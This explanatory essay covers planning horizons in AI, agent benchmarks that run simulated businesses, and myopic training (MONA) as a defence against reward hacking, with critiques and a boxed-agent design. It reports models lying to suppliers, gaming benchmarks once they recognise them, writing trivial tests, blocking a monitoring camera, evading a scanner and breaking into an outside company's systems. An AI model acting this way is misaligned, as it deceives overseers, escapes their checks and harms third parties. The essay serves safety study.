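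### Changing the horizon after training

An operator can change a rolling-horizon planner's horizon by changing one number before the next plan. A trained network's horizon is usually built in during training through the discount factor γ, so changing it means retraining the network.

Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, propose a way to avoid retraining a network for every new setting. The network is trained at a few settings, and a second model is then trained to predict how it would behave at the settings in between. One use they propose is a diabetes treatment system whose discount factor, γ, a patient could lower before an important event and raise again afterwards.

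The paper doesn't test the method on the discount factor γ. Its closest experiment is a simulated cancer treatment, in which a reward weight balances shrinking the tumor against protecting immune cells. The researchers trained policies with weights of 0, 5 and 10, then predicted policies for eight weights in between. The predicted policies earned an average reward of 102, compared with 41 for the best competing method. Training one policy took about 3.5 hours, while training the predictor took about 15 minutes.

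Policies for intermediate discount factors may be harder to predict this way because the best action can change abruptly. In the hazard fork, a predictor trained on the policies for γ = 0.2 and 0.9 would have only examples of going left, and so no basis for going right at 0.5, where right is better. Amad and van der Schaar acknowledge that erratic changes between the training settings make the task difficult. For a treatment system, an engineer would have to train and check extra policies wherever such a reversal could do harm.

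### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a model such as GPT-6 or Claude to take actions, like writing code or sending emails. It usually has no discount factor that an operator could look up or change. Its horizon depends instead on its training, its instructions and what it can remember.

In the most widely used published training methods, the model attempts a task and receives a single reward at the end, such as for code that passes its tests. Training then makes the whole attempt more or less likely, without discounting the reward for earlier words. This is a cut-off at the end of the attempt, with γ = 1 before it. If the code fails six months later, that doesn't affect training unless someone includes it in the reward. A reviewer's score for how easy the code will be to maintain could serve as a terminal value. Developers of the leading models publish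 few details, so their latest methods may differ.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* uses discounting to favor shorter reasoning. But the effective horizon depends heavily on the size of a step. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If each token is a step, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 tokens, about the length of a paragraph.

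An episode ends when the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on time, cost or number of messages. The agent may lose information well before then, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run a simulated startup for a year, agents can look back only 20 turns and must record anything they will need later in a notepad. Agents that didn't record which clients had cheated them repeated the same costly mistakes. The consequences of a bad contract fell within the year, but these agents no longer had the information they needed to avoid them.

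### What a simulated year shows

Several tests now require an agent to run a business for a simulated year. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, had models manage a vending machine. Each task was simple, but a run took more than 20 million tokens. Results varied widely, and some runs went off course and never recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

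Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's successor to that test. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays a $2 daily fee. If it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day, and 60 to 100 million tokens.

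The instructions set the horizon in words, by counting only the bank balance after one year and excluding unrealized profits. Stock left in the machine on the last day has a terminal value of zero, so the best plan sells everything before then, as in the battery example. That plan is correct for the test but would be a poor way to run a business that stays open.

By September 2026, the best models could keep going for the whole year. Andon Labs reports that the top performers used their tools at a steady rate throughout and were good at finding low prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate, not based on people taking the test, that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

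Newer models don't always score higher. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, while its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged $11,182. The older model's average has a stated margin of about $2,100, so chance could account for much of the gap. More runs would make the comparison more reliable, but one simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees.

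A high balance isn't evidence of good conduct either. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. In the test, such behavior counts against the agent only if it lowers the balance before the year ends.

Some models also recognize the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the benchmark from its paper. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th. Its caution makes the score a less reliable guide to how it would run a real business.

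Other tests emphasize late consequences more. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop in which news from suppliers arrives promptly but the results of orders come later, so the agent has to follow each order and reconsider earlier decisions. The paper reports 48 runs across eight models, each lasting 365 simulated days. The best combination of model and supporting software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

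*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the simulation to 500 days of running a software startup. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and future cash under different plans, much as a rolling-horizon controller uses a model. Current models still had trouble combining long-range planning with gathering information and adapting to change.

### Long tasks and distant consequences

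AI researchers also use "time horizon" for the length of task that a model can complete, usually measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This is different from how far ahead the model considers consequences. For example, an agent may work on a program for eight hours and consider only whether the tests pass. A credit-scoring system takes less than a second to make a decision based on a prediction about the next 12 months.

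Long coding tasks are a weak test of how well an agent weighs consequences. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that these tasks have a correct answer and that the world doesn't change while the agent works. In a business, today's price affects next month's customers, and there is no answer key. Both settings require an agent to stay consistent, but only the business requires it to weigh a gain now against a loss later.

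Simulated-year tests combine these abilities in one score. An agent may finish with little money because it forgot an order, negotiated badly or gave too little weight to later sales, and its final balance doesn't show which. A more specific test would offer the same agent the same choice with different amounts of time left. Suppose a supplier offers a discount on a bulk order that takes 30 days to sell. An agent that applies its one-year horizon correctly should accept on day 100 and refuse on day 360, when most of the stock would still be unsold when the year ended. If it makes the same choice on both days, it isn't using the horizon in its instructions, even if it can keep the business running for many months.

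## Shortening the horizon as a safety measure, and its limits

An agent that runs a business for a year needs a long horizon to do the job well. But a long horizon also gives it a reason to prepare for rewards months away, sometimes in ways its operator may not want. For example, it might disable a check on its accounts in March to make cheating easier in June. Some safety researchers therefore propose training systems with a short horizon, so that they have no incentive to prepare for rewards beyond it.

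This proposal mainly targets *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In the single-step kind, one bad action earns a high reward, such as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. The multi-step kind takes at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. A short horizon can help only with the multi-step kind.

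### Blocking the camera

One of their test problems illustrates the argument. A simulated agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per move, so it can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

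Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and the exploit takes 15. The intended route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that adds up all its rewards will block the camera.

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 compares only immediate rewards. Moving a box in front of the camera carries the same 0.01 penalty as any other move, including walking toward a box. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either move, so with nothing else to guide it, it is harmless but nearly useless.

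### Foresight from an overseer

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method that Google DeepMind published in January 2025. The agent optimizes one step at a time, but an overseer adds a score for how useful each action seems for the future. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action with the highest expected value of

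r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(0) + r_A(0)

where r_I(0) is the immediate reward and r_A(0) is the overseer's approval. The approval does the job of a terminal value after a one-step plan. It must come from a forecast, and the overseer may not wait to find out what the action leads to.

In the camera problem, suppose the agent can step toward a box or start moving the other box toward the camera. After the first move, the overseer expects the job to take 4 more moves, so the approval is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. After the second, the overseer expects 8 more, because the agent has gone out of its way, and the approval is 0.92. The first move scores higher without the overseer having to recognize the second as the start of an exploit, or even know that the camera could be blocked.

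Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of training can produce an agent that does better than its overseer. Suppose one action earns 3 now and leaves the overseer able to earn 5 more, while another earns nothing now and leaves the overseer able to earn 7 more. The overseer would habitually choose the second action, for a total of 7, but the MONA agent chooses the first, for a total of 8. If the approval always equals the overseer's exact expected future reward, the agent's expected total is at least as high as the overseer's from every situation.

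Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the agent is optimal if the approval equals the future reward of an optimal policy. This is safe only if the reward is correct. In the camera problem, the optimal policy for the written reward is to block the camera, so an overseer who forecast that reward perfectly would approve of blocking it. For their experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead calculated approval from a policy that pushes in a single box, as intended.

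### The incentive theorem

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable X if it could score higher by controlling X directly. Researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action through X to something that counts toward its score.

Let a(i) be the action at step i, s(i) the situation it produces, and T the last step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing a(i):

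- an agent under ordinary training has a control incentive over every situation s(i), …, s(T) and every reward r(i), …, r(T)
- a MONA agent has one over s(i), r_I(i) and r_A(i), and over no later situation or reward.

The proof works by tracing the arrows in the causal diagram. In ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and so on, and every later reward counts toward the action's score. Under MONA, the action a(i) still affects later situations, but later rewards don't count toward its score, so no path through a later situation leads to anything that counts toward that score.

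Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater think that a useless action will pay off. The theorem also depends on the diagram being right. If the approval is based on what happens later, the diagram needs an arrow from later situations to the approval, and the agent again has an incentive to control those situations.

### Three experiments

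Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three problems. In each, both methods used the same rewards and approval and differed only in whether training credited an early action with later rewards.

In the first problem, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length.

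The score for tests was weighted a tenth as much as the score for code. Suppose careful tests and trivial ones both get a full score of 1, but the code passes 80% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 with careful tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing either kind of test is 0.1.

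After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was exploiting this gap. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward, but its code did better on tests that the researchers had held back. They ran each method ten times.

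MONA didn't reward the model for writing tests that covered the whole task, so the better tests probably reflect what the model already tended to write. A model that tended to write worse tests before training might not have improved as much. The researchers had also told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such tasks for training to make a visible difference.

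The second problem involved simulated loan applications. Ordinary training taught a model to use information it was supposed to ignore while avoiding detection, but MONA did not.

In the third problem, the camera grid, the researchers could vary the horizon. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. The agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

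In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the exploit appeared. To choose a horizon this way, a designer would need to know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, and designers rarely know that about a real system.

To check whether MONA worked only because the agent never happened to try the exploit, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit and taught the intended behavior about as quickly as training from scratch. Changing the incentive was therefore enough to remove the exploit in this problem.

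### Checking the camera result

Heath (2026), an independent researcher, published a partial reproduction in March 2026, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath calculated how often each behavior occurred in the original team's released data, which confirmed the published contrast without a new training run. Heath then trained agents with *learned approval*, which replaces the perfect forecast with two simple statistical models. One predicts the probability that the agent will behave as intended, and the other predicts the probability that it will exploit the reward. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

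| Training | Exploits the reward | Behaves as intended | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | About 88% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and usually failed at the task. An agent that can barely push a box has little chance of discovering a two-box exploit. With more training, it might learn the job, the exploit or both. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run, so chance may have affected the figures.

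Learned approval matters because nobody has a perfect forecast outside a toy problem. A model that predicts good behavior can make mistakes, and an agent can learn to exploit them within a single step.

### What MONA gives up

Single-step exploits remain possible. In the coding problem, the model could write a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that this happened in some cases. In the final version, the penalty for long code outweighed the reward for doing this. They argue that single-step exploits are usually easier to detect and less dangerous, because a single action offers less opportunity to interfere with its own evaluation.

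That argument depends on the size of a step, which has no fixed length in clock time. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it could act on. If an agent starts a program and gets no feedback until the program finishes three weeks later, those three weeks are one step, and even a myopic agent has an incentive to plan across all of them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and smaller, by a safe margin, than the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, nobody may know how small the steps would have to be.

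Agents trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by its apparent usefulness would probably have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

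For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this sacrifice too large and recommended better monitoring instead, but they expected monitoring to become less reliable as systems improved. Suppose an agent whose job is to make money starts emailing malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If its trainers then penalize whatever the scanner detects, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing a file earns extra approval only if the overseer thinks it useful, so training gives the agent no reason to compress the software to evade the scanner.

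### When approval follows results

An overseer who has to forecast the value of every action will be tempted to wait for the results instead. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this. After each first step, a copy of the model that was no longer learning finished the task, and its result was used as the approval for that step. The agent learned to write first steps that led the copy to complete the exploit. Multi-step reward hacking came back even though each step was still optimized separately.

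They describe a range of ways to set approval, which the table lists in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues the task | Depends on the quality of the forecast |
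| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may approve of an exploit because it will earn reward |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward earned | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Exploits that work in the simulator come back |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and uses the reward | The method is now ordinary training |

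The researchers expect the second option to be best in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. They left a comparison of the whole range to later work, and Heath's small trial covers only part of that range.

This limits how MONA can use the long experiments that companies run on their products. An overseer who has read about Pandora's 21-month test can reasonably expect extra advertisements to drive listeners away, and can approve of them less for that reason. But if the overseer bases approval on how many listeners this agent actually loses, the agent gains an incentive to influence that number.

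### A cost on day 366

A designer may hope that a time horizon limits how far into the future a system's actions have effects. Suppose a system can choose between option A, which gains 10 today and loses nothing later, and option B, which gains 11 today but loses 100 on day 366.

With a one-year cut-off, the large loss comes one day too late to count. B is then worth 11 and A is worth 10, so the system chooses B.

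With discounting and an effective horizon of 365 daily steps, γ is 1 − 1/365, or about 0.9973. The cost has a weight of γ^366, or about 0.366, so option B is worth 11 − 36.6 = −25.6, and the system chooses A.

Discounting gets this choice right without a boundary at one year. The system prefers A as long as 100γ^t is more than 1, where t is the number of days until the cost. This is true for up to 1,678 days, or about 4.6 years. If the cost were 1,000, it would be true for about 6.9 years.

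Discounting later outcomes instead of cutting them off has a drawback for safety. If a loss of 100 on day 366 can change today's choice, so can a reward of 100, and the system then has a reason to give up as much as 36.6 today to secure that reward. A cut-off removes the incentive to prepare for anything after the deadline, but also the incentive to avoid harm after it. Farquhar and colleagues use a cut-off in the version of MONA with a horizon of several steps, because it guarantees that later rewards have no direct influence. The overseer then has to account for later harm when deciding what to approve.

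Moving the end date forward every day doesn't help either if B can't be undone.

### Bounded objectives, unbounded effects

A system with a deadline can still have good reasons to acquire resources. Suppose an agent has 30 days to earn as much as it can by renting out computing power. A server costs 10 and earns 1 a day, so buying one on the first day makes a profit of 20. Buying one is profitable until only 10 days remain. An agent with a one-week deadline would never buy this server, but it would still buy anything that pays for itself in less than a week, including access to other people's computers if nothing stopped it.

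The same deadline can also favor lasting commitments. Suppose an agent needs an office for a month and wants to keep that month's costs low. It can rent by the month for $1,200, or sign a five-year lease at $1,000 a month with the first month free. The lease costs nothing in the first month, but the agent's owner then owes $59,000 over the other 59 months. A shorter horizon makes the agent more likely to sign the lease, because it counts only the free month.

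In both cases, the deadline limits which results count toward the agent's score, but not how long the agent's actions can affect the world. A myopic agent has no incentive either to keep the servers after day 30 or to return them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working on a bounded task, a cybersecurity evaluation.

Under MONA, the overseer would catch the lease if they read the contract, since signing it is a single action with a visible long-term cost. MONA would be less effective against many small purchases that each look reasonable. To catch those, the overseer would have to consider the running total when scoring each one.

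### Incentives that a longer loop reveals

A system with a short objective can also learn far-sighted behavior by accident, when the action with the highest immediate reward sets up a later exploit. Chance can also favor the shorter horizon, as in the hazard fork. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. They consider finding an exploit by chance much less dangerous than searching for one, but they can't rule it out.

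A more systematic cause is a second selection process with a longer horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts which articles people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience. If it drives away readers with varied tastes, the remaining readers are easier to predict.

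Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learning method would discover the behavior more often than by chance given unlimited training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A myopic recommender doesn't account for how today's articles affect next month's audience, so the incentive to change the audience may be present but hidden.

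They tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays each round against its own previous choice. Suppose cooperating subtracts 1 from the present round's reward and adds 2 to the next round's, while defecting changes neither. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect, because it counts only the present round's reward. Over ten rounds, however, an agent that always cooperates earns 9 × 2 − 10 = 8, while one that always defects earns 0.

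Engineers might train many such agents with *population-based training*, which regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20% of learners with copies from the top 20% and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. Because this method compares results after many rounds, it can favor cooperators even though each agent's own objective covers a single round.

In the experiments, simple learning methods behaved myopically, but adding population-based training often produced the far-sighted behavior. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed the test even without population-based training. Setting γ to 0 therefore didn't guarantee myopic behavior. The same effect appeared in a prediction task, where some systems learned to make one forecast worse because this made a later one easier.

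Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender and found that population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations would change users' interests, it shows that an outer loop such as population-based training can strengthen this effect, but not how large the effect is on real platforms.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then loses 1 point and the next learner to arrive gains 2, so cooperating no longer raises the learner's own score. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation, and they concluded that such systems need other remedies.

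People can create the same kind of outer loop without any special algorithm. Suppose a company trains 20 notification policies with a one-day horizon, runs them all for three months and keeps the one with the most active users. The company will tend to keep a policy that happens to build habits over three months, despite the one-day training horizon. To keep a system myopic, a company has to watch how it selects between versions as well as how it trains each one.

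### Goals beyond the training horizon

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that training a system on a short-term objective doesn't ensure that it plans only for the short term, because training rewards behavior, and the same behavior can come from different goals. If an overseer approves of actions that are good for the next year, a system can earn high approval by learning to predict what will happen over the next year. It may then use that ability for goals of its own.

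Ngo supports this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define an ordinary reward as

R = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An ordinary agent that maximizes its discounted total of R then values each action at exactly M(s, a). For example, if γ is 0.9, the approval for an action is 10 and the best approval at the next step is 8, then R is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. The ordinary agent adds 0.9 × 8 from the next step and gets 10 again. The myopic agent and the ordinary agent have the same best policy, so the myopic formula by itself can't be what makes a system safe.

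He also doubts that overseers can be both useful and hard to manipulate. His example is a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge whether the first paragraph belongs to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict much of what follows. If the system plans to include propaganda later, an overseer who predicts it in enough detail may be influenced by it and approve the first paragraph for that reason. An overseer who can't predict that much detail may also be unable to judge a complicated but honest plan.

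The equivalence has limits, as Ngo accepts, because it assumes that the agent can't influence the training process. If an agent could tamper with its future rewards, ordinary training would encourage it to reach the point where it can do so, while a myopic agent would have little reason to.

The two methods also tend to go wrong in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues argue that rewarding results over a long period encourages subgoals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. MONA's training encourages these only when the overseer thinks the particular action is a good idea. The formula for R gives an ordinary reward with the same effect, but that reward is derived from the overseer's approval, and designers who write a reward for results don't get it by default.

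This reply concerns what training encourages, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that it doesn't establish what a trained system will do. A system might reason about its own situation and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. Training wouldn't reward this behavior but might still select a system that does it. Such a system could also have learned a goal that matched its reward during training but differs from it elsewhere, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*.

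In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith argues that short training episodes don't remove the danger if they are meant to produce long-term planning. He thinks such training makes a system more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode. MONA's approval could count as such training when it rewards actions for their value months later. A myopic system without this kind of approval would be less exposed to the problem but less useful for long tasks.

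None of the three MONA experiments tests for this. They measure whether an agent exploits a reward within two steps or 50 moves, and an agent with a more distant goal could behave well over that period. A test would have to give the trained system a chance to gain something after its last rewarded step and compare its behavior with that of a system without that chance. Even then, a system that recognized the test might behave differently in real use.

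### A sealed room

Another approach limits both the system's objective and its access to the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) analyzes one such design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the reward of the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode.

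To affect anything outside, the agent would have to get the door open, for instance by persuading the operator to leave. Once the door is open, the agent can earn no more reward in that episode, so gaining power outside can't increase its reward. By contrast, the three researchers argue that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, would eventually seek unlimited power so that it could control its own rewards.

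Sealing an agent in a room restricts it more than a deadline does. With only a deadline, the agent that bought servers could affect the outside world on day 1 and collect the profit by day 30. In a sealed room, an agent can't affect the outside world until its rewards have stopped.

Under their assumptions, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually reaches human-level intelligence and has no incentive to seek outside power. The result holds "in the limit", after enough learning, and they have only informal arguments about the period before that. During that period, an agent that wrongly believed rewards would continue after the door opened could have a reason to open it. They also say the design isn't practical with present methods. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, reaches the same conclusion with the same limitations.

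The proof concerns an agent that actually maximizes its reward for the episode. If training produced a system with goals outside the room, as Ngo fears, an open door would be valuable to it even without further reward. The walls would still make escape harder, and a spending limit would still stop an agent from signing a $59,000 lease, whatever its goals.

Even a working box can't contain all of the agent's effects, because the operator wants to use the agent's answers outside it. If the agent recommends a drug and the operator prescribes it after leaving the room, the drug can damage a patient's kidneys eight months later. The agent would have had no incentive to cause that damage, but also none to prevent it unless the operator considered the risk when giving the reward.
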